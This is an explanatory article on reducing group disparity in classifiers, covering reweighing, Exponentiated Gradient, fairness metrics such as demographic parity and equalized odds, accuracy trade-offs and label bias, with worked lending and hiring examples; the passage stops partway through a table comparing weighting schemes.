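# Reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient: reducing group disparity in classifiers before and during training

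## Group disparity and the three points at which it can be reduced

Reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient are methods for training a classifier whose decisions differ less between groups of people, such as women and men. A classifier is a rule, learned from past cases, that sorts cases into two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. Reweighing weights each past case before training so that group and outcome are statistically independent in the weighted data. Kamiran and Calders (2011) described it in full in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, building on their 2009 paper with Pechenizkiy. Exponentiated Gradient trains the classifier repeatedly under an explicit limit on the disparity and returns a random mixture of the resulting classifiers. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*.

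Both methods address disparities that classifiers learn from past cases. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that has recorded for years which candidates companies hired, and now wants a model to do part of the matching. For senior board positions, the companies systematically favoured white men, and a model that fits the records well will do the same. This bias in the recorded outcomes is usually called label bias. A disparity can also arise from accurate records. In another of their examples, a bank wants to know whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage if the borrower lost a job, but cannot observe this. If family support correlates with ethnicity, ethnicity predicts risk, and a model trained for accuracy will use it.

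### Measuring the disparity

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The features X are what the lender knows about an applicant when it decides: income, payment history and loan amount. The label Y is the outcome to predict, here 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The protected attribute A, here sex, defines the groups whose outcomes the lender compares. The classifier's prediction Ŷ is 1 for approval. The lender tests a classifier on 200 of its past borrowers (the counts are invented).

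| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 100 |
| Women | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 100 |

Three rates for each group follow from these counts.

| Rate | Definition | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of the group that the classifier approves | 60/100 = 60% | 36/100 = 36% | 24 points |
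| True positive rate | share approved among those who repaid | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | share approved among those who defaulted | 12/40 = 30% | 12/60 = 20% | 10 points |

Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same selection rate. The parity gap is the selection rate of the favoured group minus that of the disadvantaged group, which is 24 points here. The gap in the labels is 20 points, because 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid, so this classifier has widened it.

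*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two measures that take the label into account. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The classifier in the table does not satisfy either measure.

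These counts illustrate the objection to demographic parity. The lender could leave its decisions about men alone and approve 60 women at random, of whom on average 24 would repay and 36 would default. The selection rates would then match at 60%, even though the lender took care only in choosing the men. A perfect classifier would approve the 60 men and 40 women who repaid, which satisfies equalized odds but leaves a parity gap of 20 points.

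The conflict is general. Write π for the share of a group that repays. The group's selection rate is then

selection rate = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate).

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different π, their selection rates are equal only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case the classifier does not distinguish those who repay from those who default. If the women in the example had the men's rates of 80% and 30%, there would be 32 + 18 = 50 approvals, and a parity gap of 10 points would remain.

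Reported figures for the same measure often differ because papers and software compute it differently. Kamiran and Calders subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the favoured group's, which gives +24 points in the example. The open-source toolkit AIF360 subtracts in the other direction and gives −24. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide for the open-source library Fairlearn, defines the difference as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, so it is never negative. If a correction overshoots and women end up 5 points ahead, the three conventions give −5, +5 and 5, and the last does not show which group is ahead. For equalized odds, Fairlearn uses the larger of the two differences in rates, here 20 points.

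Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. The overall selection rate in the example is 48%, so each sex lies 12 points away from it, and their measure comes to 12 where the parity gap is 24. This matters for anyone who sets a slack ε, the disparity that a constraint still permits. With two groups of equal size, a slack of 0.05 on their measure allows a parity gap of up to 10 points. (With unequal groups the smaller one lies further from the overall rate, and the permitted gap is ε divided by the larger group's share.)

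Some users report a ratio, here 36/60 = 0.6, and compare it with 0.8. That threshold, the "four-fifths rule", comes from US federal employment law and, according to Fairlearn's guide, has no validity outside that setting. Which group is worse off also depends on which outcome is coded as 1. In recidivism data, a prediction of 1 usually means "will reoffend", so the classifier disadvantages the group with the higher rate.

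### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest remedy is to remove the protected attribute A from the features. Kamiran and Calders tested this on four datasets with a decision tree, a model that splits cases on one feature after another. They trained the tree with and without A on otherwise unaltered data and measured the parity gap in its predictions.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Change in points |
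|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |

In Census Income, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attribute is sex. Deleting it left the gap between men and women almost unchanged but slightly larger. In the Dutch census, where the label is whether someone has a prestigious occupation, deleting sex removed about half of the gap, leaving nearly 18 points. A user can't tell from the procedure beforehand which of the two results to expect.

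The features that remain in the data explain the failure. Census Income also records marital status, occupation, weekly hours and a "relationship" field whose values include husband and wife, so a tree can use that field to determine many people's sex directly. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings, but they are more commonly called proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the proxies in lending. Several features can also act as a proxy together even when none does alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which can reveal gender.

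As a baseline, Kamiran and Calders also deleted proxies, removing first sex and then the columns most correlated with it, one at a time. This reduced both the gap and accuracy, and on Census Income almost all their combinations of a preprocessing method and a learner offered a better trade-off between the two. Correlation is also an unreliable guide to proxies. In Sharma's example, a yes/no feature is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for only some of its members. The feature may be only weakly correlated with group membership, yet every "yes" identifies a member.

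Deletion nonetheless remains standard practice in US lending. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Most of those who described a remedy named "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and measures the disparity again. Many of them thought it no longer worked for complex models.

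### Before, during and after training

An institution can reduce group disparity at three points. Pre-processing acts on the labelled training data. In-processing acts on the training itself, in which a base learner (an ordinary training algorithm such as logistic regression or boosted trees) fits a classifier to the data. Post-processing acts on the finished classifier or on the scores or decisions it produces for new applicants. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on such methods and found 123 that used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing. These add up to more than 341 because some publications combine stages.

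The table sets out what one method of each kind demands of its user.

| Method | Stage | What the user must be able to change | A needed for training or fitting? | A needed for each new decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Pre-processing | The weights of the training examples | Yes | No |
| Exponentiated Gradient | In-processing | The training run, which it repeats with new weights | Yes | No |
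| Separate thresholds by group | Post-processing | The cut-off that turns a score into a decision | Yes | Yes |

Exponentiated Gradient is only loosely an in-processing method. Many in-processing methods rewrite the learner's objective, so each works for only one family of models. Agarwal and colleagues treat the base learner as a black box and require only that it accept weighted examples. The user needs control over the training run but not over the learner's code. A company that buys finished scores from a vendor controls neither, so it can use only post-processing. Hardt and colleagues designed their post-processing method for this situation. It does not change training, and at decision time it uses only the score and the protected attribute.

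The "no" in the last column applies only if the user leaves A out of the features, because a classifier trained with A as a feature also needs it for each new applicant. Reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient use A to steer training either way, and published experiments differ on whether to include it as a feature. Agarwal and colleagues included it so that post-processing would not be the only method with access to A at prediction. Kamiran and Calders ran their Census Income experiments both ways, with very similar results, but preferred to withhold A at prediction. They argued that a classifier could otherwise cancel one form of discrimination with another, for which its user may be legally accountable, and that it is contradictory to base decisions on an attribute in order to make them independent of it.

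All three methods need A at some point before deployment, and in practice that can be the hardest requirement to meet. At many of the lenders in the study by Black and colleagues, the people who build models are not allowed to see protected data, and a separate team does the testing. Except for mortgages, lenders generally do not have applicants' self-reported race and infer it from surname and address. US law forbids disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on a protected characteristic, and many firms take this to rule out any use of the characteristic while building a model, which would exclude both reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but it affects what firms do. Using inferred group membership can also bias the estimate of the disparity, and any weights computed from it will carry the same errors.

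### Training with example weights

Reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient both work by way of example weights. Ordinary training looks for a classifier that makes few errors on the training data, and every error counts the same. With weights, example i counts Wᵢ times, and the learner tries to minimise

W₁·[error on example 1] + W₂·[error on example 2] + … + Wₙ·[error on example n],

where each bracket is 1 if the classifier gets that example wrong and 0 if it does not. In practice, learners such as logistic regression minimise a smooth substitute for the error count, and the weights multiply that instead. Eickenberg (2017), in *Are sample weights normalized?*, offers a helpful way to think of it: a weight of 10 is like putting the example into the dataset ten times. For some learners this is exactly true and for others approximately.

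The lender's table shows how weights can change which classifier training selects. The classifier there makes 52 errors. It refuses 12 men and 16 women who repaid, and approves 12 men and 12 women who defaulted. A second classifier approves ten more women, of whom four repaid and six defaulted. It wrongly refuses 12 women instead of 16 and wrongly approves 18 instead of 12, which makes 54 errors. Unweighted training selects the original classifier because it makes fewer errors. If every woman who repaid has a weight of 2 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the original classifier's weighted error is 12 + 12 + 2 × 16 + 12 = 68, and the second's is 12 + 12 + 2 × 12 + 18 = 66. Training then selects the second classifier, and the parity gap falls from 24 points to 14.

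The labels and features are unchanged, and sex does not have to be a feature because it affects training only through the weights. The 2 in this example is arbitrary. Reweighing calculates its weights from how often each combination of group and label occurs, while Exponentiated Gradient adjusts its weights between training rounds based on the remaining disparity.

Many learners accept weights directly. A decision tree, for example, can add up weights instead of counting cases. For learners that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the training set so that the weights determine how many examples come from each combination of group and label. Some examples then appear several times and others drop out. Both methods change only the training data. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy and disparity on separate, unmodified test data, because a small disparity in reweighted data would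 not show how the classifier treats the people it will be used on.

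## Choosing which disparity to remove and estimating what it will cost

Before using either method, someone has to decide which disparity to reduce. Reweighing leaves little choice because it makes group and label independent in the training data, so it aims at equal selection rates. Exponentiated Gradient can enforce demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. Which of these makes sense depends largely on whether the labels are correct.

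Equalized odds and equal opportunity both compare predictions with labels. That is reasonable when the label records a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid, but less so when it records someone's earlier decision. A classifier that copied a prejudiced recruiter's decisions exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both men and women, so it would satisfy equalized odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore assumes objectively labelled data in its analysis of equalized odds, and acknowledges that this may be unrealistic for hiring decisions. Demographic parity does not use labels, so label errors cannot distort it, but anyone who uses it has to assume that equal selection rates are the right goal.

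*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of bias in data, label bias and selection bias. Label bias affected a widely used US healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Selection bias occurs when some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the data. For example, the Dutch tax administration trained a fraud model on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens were more likely to report foreigners, the data contained too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch nationals.

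Lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them, so they have no repayment labels for rejected applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers two ways to measure disparity when these labels are missing. The lender can measure it among accepted applicants only, which the paper calls naive, or predict the missing labels with a second model and measure it for everyone. The accuracy of the second method depends on the accuracy of the predicted labels. A lender can calculate selection rates for all applicants without either method.

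### The cost for a perfect classifier

Kamiran and Calders proved two theorems about how much accuracy a classifier must give up to reduce the parity gap. Both assume the recorded labels are correct. Suppose there are d people, of whom d_b belong to the disadvantaged group and d_w to the favoured group.

The first theorem starts from a perfect classifier, whose parity gap equals the gap in the labels. Any change to its predictions creates an error and costs 1/d of accuracy. Accepting one more person from the disadvantaged group narrows the gap by 1/d_b, while refusing one more person from the favoured group narrows it by 1/d_w. A change in the smaller group therefore narrows the gap more for the same cost, and the cheapest approach is to make every change there:

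accuracy lost = (min(d_b, d_w) / d) × gap removed.

This changes the total number of people accepted, which is impossible if a university has a fixed number of places. To keep the total constant, each extra acceptance in the disadvantaged group requires a refusal in the favoured group. Such a pair creates two errors, costing 2/d of accuracy, and narrows the gap by 1/d_b + 1/d_w, which equals d/(d_b·d_w). Dividing the first by the second gives

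accuracy lost = (2·d_b·d_w / d²) × gap removed.

Census Income has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the share with a high income is 19.45 percentage points higher among men. The table shows how much accuracy a perfect classifier would lose if its predictions were changed to remove this gap.

| | Overall selection rate may change | Overall selection rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changes needed | about 3,149 women from low to high income | about 2,105 women from low to high, and as many men from high to low |
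| Accuracy lost per point of gap | 0.33 points | 0.44 points |
| Accuracy lost for the whole gap | 6.4 points | 8.6 points |

The accuracy loss is largest when the groups are the same size, in which case both formulas give a loss of 0.5 points per point of gap removed. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, they give 0.10 and 0.18 points.

These losses in accuracy apply to demographic parity. Menon and Williamson found in 2018 that the loss depends on how closely the label is aligned with the protected attribute. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) points out that this correlation does not limit the accuracy achievable under equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies.

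The most accurate classifier rarely satisfies equalized odds by itself. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) gives exact conditions for when it does, assuming one feature that is normally distributed within each combination of group and label. For the groups to have equal true and false positive rates at every decision threshold, three quantities must be the same in both groups: the odds of a positive label, the ratio between the spread of the positives and that of the negatives, and the distance between their averages relative to the spread.

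### Imperfect classifiers and borderline cases

Changing an imperfect classifier's predictions lowers accuracy less than changing a perfect classifier's, because some of the imperfect classifier's predictions were already wrong. If the classifier has accuracy acc, changing a randomly chosen prediction adds an error with probability acc and removes one with probability 1 − acc, so each change adds acc − (1 − acc) = 2·acc − 1 errors on average. Kamiran and Calders's second theorem multiplies both formulas by this factor, and the gap to remove is now the gap in the classifier's own predictions.

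We can check this formula on the lender from the previous section. Its classifier is right in 148 of 200 cases, or 74%, so the factor is 0.48. Removing the gap of 24 points should lower accuracy by 0.48 × 0.5 × 24 = 5.8 points. Suppose the lender approves 24 of the 64 refused women at random. On average, 6 of them would have repaid and 18 would have defaulted, so errors rise from 52 to 64 and accuracy falls by 6 points. The estimate is slightly low because the classifier was right for 75% of the refused women, compared with 74% of all applicants. The formula will underestimate the loss by more when a classifier is much more accurate on the cases whose predictions change than it is overall.

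If the classifier produces scores, a lender can lose less accuracy by approving the refused women with the highest scores, about whom the classifier was least certain, than by choosing at random. The second classifier in the previous section, which approved ten more women, narrowed the gap by 10 points and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Approving ten refused women at random would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. As the lender approves more women, it reaches those about whom the classifier was more certain, so narrowing the gap by each further point reduces accuracy more.

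Kamiran and Calders tested this case on Census Income instead of deriving a formula. Using three types of classifier and a separate cut-off for each sex, they found considerably better trade-offs than with random changes. They regard these results as an upper limit for methods such as reweighing, which do not use the protected attribute at prediction time.

Their preferential sampling method applies the same idea when resampling the training data to make group and label independent. It ranks the examples by how likely they are to be positive, then duplicates or deletes those closest to the boundary between the classes. It duplicates positive women and negative men, because there are too few of them, and deletes negative women and positive men, because there are too many.

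With a decision tree on Census Income, preferential sampling reduced the parity gap by 13.16 points, from 16.48% to 3.32%, and accuracy by 1.75 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. Randomly changing the original tree's predictions to get the same reduction in the gap would have lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points according to the second theorem, or 4.2 with the overall selection rate held constant. Predicting a low income for everyone gives no gap and an accuracy of 76.3%.

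The theorems also take the starting classifier as given. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that a trade-off is inevitable only if accuracy for the worse-off group cannot be increased. It cites work in which researchers improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had. A lender whose model predicts poorly for women because it lacks useful information about them may lose less accuracy than the formulas suggest, or none.

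### Accuracy measured against biased labels

All of these estimates count a prediction as an error if it differs from the recorded label. If the labels are biased, some of the predictions counted as errors are correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, half of each group are qualified, and their features show which half. Past recruiters labelled every man correctly but labelled a random 30 of the 50 qualified women as unsuitable.

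| Classifier | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 50 qualified men and no women | 90% | 75% | 50 points |
| Accepts all 100 qualified people | 85% | 100% | 0 points |

Ordinary training selects the first classifier. Among qualified women, 30 have a negative label and 20 have a positive one, so rejecting them all produces fewer errors against the recorded labels. Someone who evaluates both classifiers on these labels will conclude that closing the gap lowers accuracy by 5 points, when it actually raises it by 25.

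Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that this situation can always be constructed. For a given biased dataset, there are ideal distributions on which the same classifier is optimal in both fairness and accuracy, even though it shows a trade-off on the dataset itself. They conclude that accuracy should be measured against ideal, unbiased data. Kamiran and Calders had considered this objection but kept the recorded labels, because any alternative requires assumptions about who was mislabelled and would favour methods that make the same assumptions. The theorem of Dutta and colleagues does not remove this difficulty, because it shows that an ideal distribution exists but not that it describes the actual applicants.

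Closing the gap also does not by itself correct the labels. If the employer accepted the qualified men and 50 randomly chosen women, the selection rates would match, but true accuracy would stay at 75% on average.

### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint leads training to the right classifier despite biased data. In their model, the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group. The true labels agree with it except with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone, so the two groups have equal shares of positive labels. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, and only its data are biased. This can happen in two ways:

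- Under-representation: a positive example from the disadvantaged group stays in the training data only with probability β.
- Label bias: a positive example from that group appears as a negative with probability ν.

Under-representation alone can make ordinary training produce the wrong classifier. Suppose η and β are both one third, and the best classifier accepts 90 women, of whom 60 have positive labels. Only 20 of those 60 stay in the data, along with all 30 negatives. Negatives now outnumber positives even among the women who should be accepted, so the trained classifier rejects them all.

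Blum and Stangl then select the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data among those that satisfy a constraint on the same data. They assume unlimited data and allow a different rule for each group. Recovery means that training returns the classifier best on the true data.

**Equal opportunity** recovers the best classifier under both kinds of bias. Because positives disappear or change label at random, the best classifier still accepts the same share of those that remain, so it still satisfies the constraint. In the hiring example, it accepts all 50 men and all 20 women with positive labels, for a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. A classifier that rejects every woman has a true positive rate of 0% for women, so it would have to reject every man too to satisfy the constraint. It would then make 70 recorded errors, compared with 30 for the best classifier.

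This works only if the data from the advantaged group are plentiful and clear enough. In the general model, negatives from the disadvantaged group can also go missing. If positives stay with probability β₊ and negatives with probability β₋, the conditions are

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition means that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than one that rejects everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than one that accepts everyone. These two comparisons are enough because the number of errors changes linearly between the best classifier and each of these extremes. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) confirmed in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints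 Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the conditions remain sufficient when η varies from person to person up to a fixed limit, provided the groups still have equal shares of positives.

**Equalized odds** recovers the best classifier when positives are missing from the training data, under the same condition as equal opportunity, but it fails under label bias. In the hiring example, the 30 mislabelled women count as negatives, so accepting them gives women a measured false positive rate of 30/80, or 37.5%, against 0% for men. If random decisions are allowed, the constrained classifier with the fewest recorded errors accepts all the qualified people and about 19 of the 50 unqualified men, which raises the men's false positive rate to match.

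**Re-weighting** here means giving positive examples from the disadvantaged group more weight until the ratio of positives to negatives matches that of the advantaged group. The men's ratio in the example is 50 to 50 and the women's is 20 to 80, so each positive woman gets a weight of 4. Among qualified women the positives then weigh 80 and the negatives 30, and training accepts them. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for either kind of bias separately. (Jiang and Nachum developed a more complex re-weighting method for label bias.)

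Reweighing can fail when a group has both missing data and wrong labels. Suppose 60 of 240 women are qualified, two thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the data, and half of the qualified women are wrongly labelled negative. The data then contains 60 unqualified women, all labelled negative, and 60 qualified women, 30 of them labelled positive. A quarter of these 120 women have positive labels, as in the advantaged group, so reweighing does not change the weights. Accepting only the qualified women and rejecting all women each produce 30 errors on this data, so training does not favour either.

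**Demographic parity** fails when a group is under-represented in the data, even if η is 0. If 30 of the 50 qualified women are missing from the hiring data, the best classifier accepts 20 of the remaining 70 women, or 29%, and 50% of the men. The way to equalise these rates with the fewest added errors is to accept 15 of the 50 unqualified women as well. Applied to the full set of applicants, that classifier accepts 65% of women and 50% of men, so it overcorrects.

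In Blum and Stangl's model, changing labels does not change who is in the data, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. Their claim that demographic parity has similar problems under label bias therefore does not follow from the model. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that label bias does not affect selection rates. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions for recovery with demographic parity. When label bias is the only problem, these conditions and those for equal opportunity both reduce to 1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

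| Constraint or correction | Positives missing | Label bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under the conditions above | Recovers, under the conditions above | Recovers, under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Re-weighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
| Demographic parity on the biased data | Fails | Recovers, under the same conditions as equal opportunity | Fails |

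The overshoot comes from measuring selection rates on an unrepresentative sample, which is often avoidable. In 2019 simulations by Wick and colleagues, one model calculated its parity gap on a separate, unbiased sample of unlabeled people. That model stayed accurate and fair under selection bias while the others overshot, a result Favier and colleagues explain with their theory. An employer that has kept every application can likewise measure the gap on all of them, even if it has labels for only some.

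Favier and colleagues are more pessimistic about reweighing than Blum and Stangl. They show that Kamiran and Calders's weights reverse a specific kind of selection bias and conclude that the method does not address label bias. The two results are compatible. Reweighing multiplies the odds of a positive label, whereas random mislabelling changes the probability linearly, so reweighing generally cannot restore the true probabilities. Blum and Stangl's model does not require this, because everyone in a group has one of only two probabilities and the weights only need to put each on the correct side of one half. With real data, where many people have probabilities near one half, reweighing may correct some decisions and not others. In Favier and colleagues' simulations with random forests, reweighing did worse than expected even under selection bias, and they could not fully explain why.

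All these recovery results depend on strong assumptions. Blum and Stangl assume that both groups have the same share of people whose true label is positive, which they defend by citing crimes where arrest rates differ greatly between groups but offending rates are similar. They also assume that bias affects those people at random within each group. If recruiters mainly undervalue women with career breaks, the women who keep their positive labels are no longer typical of qualified women, and the recovery guarantee for equal opportunity no longer holds.

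Data can sometimes rule these assumptions out. In an example by Favier and colleagues, every man with a PhD has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one, so random mislabelling cannot have affected the men, and their positive rate of 71% must be the true one. Two thirds of the women with PhDs have positive labels, so at least two thirds of the truly positive women were labelled correctly. Since 10 of the 37 women have positive labels, at most 15 (41%) can be truly positive. Random label bias therefore cannot explain the whole difference between men and women, and a user who assumed equal true rates would either be wrong or have to explain the bias another way.

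### Tests with both biased and unbiased labels

A few datasets contain both biased and unbiased labels, so researchers can train on the biased ones and evaluate on the unbiased ones. *ABCFair* (2024) did this with data on school performance. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. Methods that had the better trade-off on biased labels did worse on unbiased ones, so researchers who compared methods in the conventional way, on biased labels, would have chosen the wrong ones.

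*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used records of 856 students, with exam results as the unbiased labels. The biased labels came from human annotators whom researchers had primed to judge male students unfavourably. The paper's method, which models how the bias arose, predicted the exam results better than the other mitigation methods it was compared with. The other methods wrongly appeared better when evaluated on the annotators' labels. This is good evidence that biased labels can reverse a ranking of methods, but it does not show how often this happens in lending or hiring, and datasets with both biased and unbiased labels are rare.

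Other tests add the bias artificially. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* changed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, then trained logistic regression on the changed data. Even changing 20% of the labels had a sizeable effect on fairness, and label bias overall had a much larger effect than under-representation. However, under-representation in that paper meant fewer members of the group overall, which is less harmful than losing only positive examples, as happens in Blum and Stangl's model.

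In simulations from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a classifier trained on unbiased data satisfied every group measure. When the data were biased, each mitigation method improved some measures and worsened others. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy slightly when historical bias affected one feature and considerably when it affected another.

Enforcing a measure on biased labels can also create a disparity. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* studies calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of people with a risk score of 30% have the outcome. It proves that making scores equally well calibrated across groups on biased labels makes them miscalibrated for groups on the true labels.

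Users therefore need some evidence of whether their labels are biased before they interpret a loss of accuracy. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) says that papers on fairness methods often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. It adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to look for bias in human judgements when the correct answers are available. An employer could, for example, have independent assessors re-evaluate a random sample of past applicants without knowing the applicants' sex. The sample can be much smaller than the training set, because it is used only to estimate how often the original labels were wrong in each group and to score the finished classifiers.

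## How reweighing sets the weights

Reweighing gives every training example a weight that depends only on its group and its label. Kamiran and Calders start from how often each combination would occur if group and label were independent. Suppose half of a company's applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got the job. Hired women should then make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. If they make up only 20%, each of them counts 30/20 = 1.5 times. In general, the weight of an example from group a with label y is the expected frequency of that combination divided by its observed frequency:

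W(a, y) = P(a)·P(y) / P(a, y).

Because P(a, y) = P(a)·P(y | a), the weight also equals P(y) / P(y | a), the label's share of the whole dataset divided by its share of the group. A positive example therefore has a weight greater than 1 if its group's positive rate is below the overall rate, and less than 1 if it is above.

These weights remove the gap in the labels exactly. Let n be the number of training examples, n_a the number in group a, n_y the number with label y, and n_ay the number with both. The weight is then n_a·n_y / (n·n_ay), so all the examples with that combination together weigh

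n_ay × W(a, y) = n_a·n_y / n.

After reweighing, the positives in group a have total weight n_a·n₁/n and the negatives have n_a·n₀/n. These add up to n_a, so each group keeps its original total. Positives make up the same share of the weight in every group, n₁/n, so the weighted data have no parity gap. The positives of all groups add up to n₁, so the overall positive rate does not change. If all examples with the same group and label must share a weight, only these weights have all three properties, because independence and the original group and label totals together fix the total weight of each combination of group and label.

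### The ten applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the calculation with ten job applicants, five of each sex. Four of the men and two of the women got the job, so the parity gap in the labels is 80% − 40% = 40 points.

| | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 3 |
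| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 2 |

With these weights, hired applicants make up 3/5 = 60% of each sex, which is also the overall hiring rate before weighting.

The groups can differ in size. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Five of the seven white firefighters and one of the three Hispanic firefighters were promoted. Reweighing gives each white firefighter a weight of 0.84 if promoted and 1.4 if not, and each Hispanic firefighter a weight of 1.8 if promoted and 0.6 if not. The weights still add up to 7 for the white firefighters and 3 for the Hispanic firefighters, so reweighing does not compensate for a group's small size.

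Reweighing also shifts individual decisions. If the learner uses the protected attribute as an input and fits the data well, weighting multiplies each person's predicted odds of a positive label by W(a, 1)/W(a, 0). For the ten applicants, this factor is 0.75/2 = 0.375 for men and 1.5/0.67 = 2.25 for women. A classifier that accepts anyone with a probability above one half will then accept a man only if his unweighted probability exceeds 73%, and a woman if hers exceeds 31%. If sex is not an input, the learner must give men and women with the same features the same prediction, so each person's shift depends on how strongly those features indicate sex.

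### The algorithm and its resampling version

The whole procedure takes four steps:

1. Count the training examples in each group, with each label, and in each combination of the two.
2. Calculate one weight per combination. Two groups and two labels give four weights.
3. Attach to each example the weight of its combination.
4. Train any learner that accepts weights, and use the resulting classifier on new cases as usual.

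Counting takes a single pass through the data, and a lender can update the counts as new records arrive. The method has no parameters to tune, so a user cannot apply only half of the correction. *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, by Liang, Hsieh and Lee, lists this as one of the method's limitations.

For learners that don't use weights, Kamiran and Calders turn the weights into sample sizes. In their example of 40 people, the disadvantaged group has 8 positives and 12 negatives, and the favoured group has 12 positives and 8 negatives. If group and label were independent, each combination of the two would contain 10 people. Uniform sampling therefore draws 10 people from each combination with equal probability and with replacement. The learner then trains on these 40 draws without weights.

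Resampling introduces randomness that weighting does not. When the procedure draws 10 times with replacement from 8 people, each person has a (7/8)¹⁰, or 26%, chance of never being drawn. On average, it omits about two of the disadvantaged group's eight positive examples, which were already scarce. A user can avoid this by keeping all eight and drawing only the two extra copies at random.

### Weights by label alone or by group alone

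Phrases such as "class-based reweighing" and "group balancing" can refer to different calculations. Class balancing gives each label the same total weight, usually because one label is rare. Group balancing gives each group the same total weight, but some authors use "group" to mean a combination of attribute and label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, point out that neither class balancing nor group balancing makes label and attribute independent. For that they use joint balancing, which has the same formula as reweighing. Comparisons of class and group balancing may also have another purpose, as in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which uses both to raise accuracy in the group where it is lowest.

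*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) also weights examples by group and label, but is designed for equalized odds. It gives each example the weight n_a / n_ay, so that positives and negatives have equal total weight within every group. The table shows each scheme's weights for the ten applicants, scaled to add up to ten.

| Weights | Women hired | Women rejected | Men hired | Men rejected | Weighted hiring rate, women | Weighted hiring rate, men |
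|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 80% |
| By label alone | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 31% | 73% |
| By group alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 80% |
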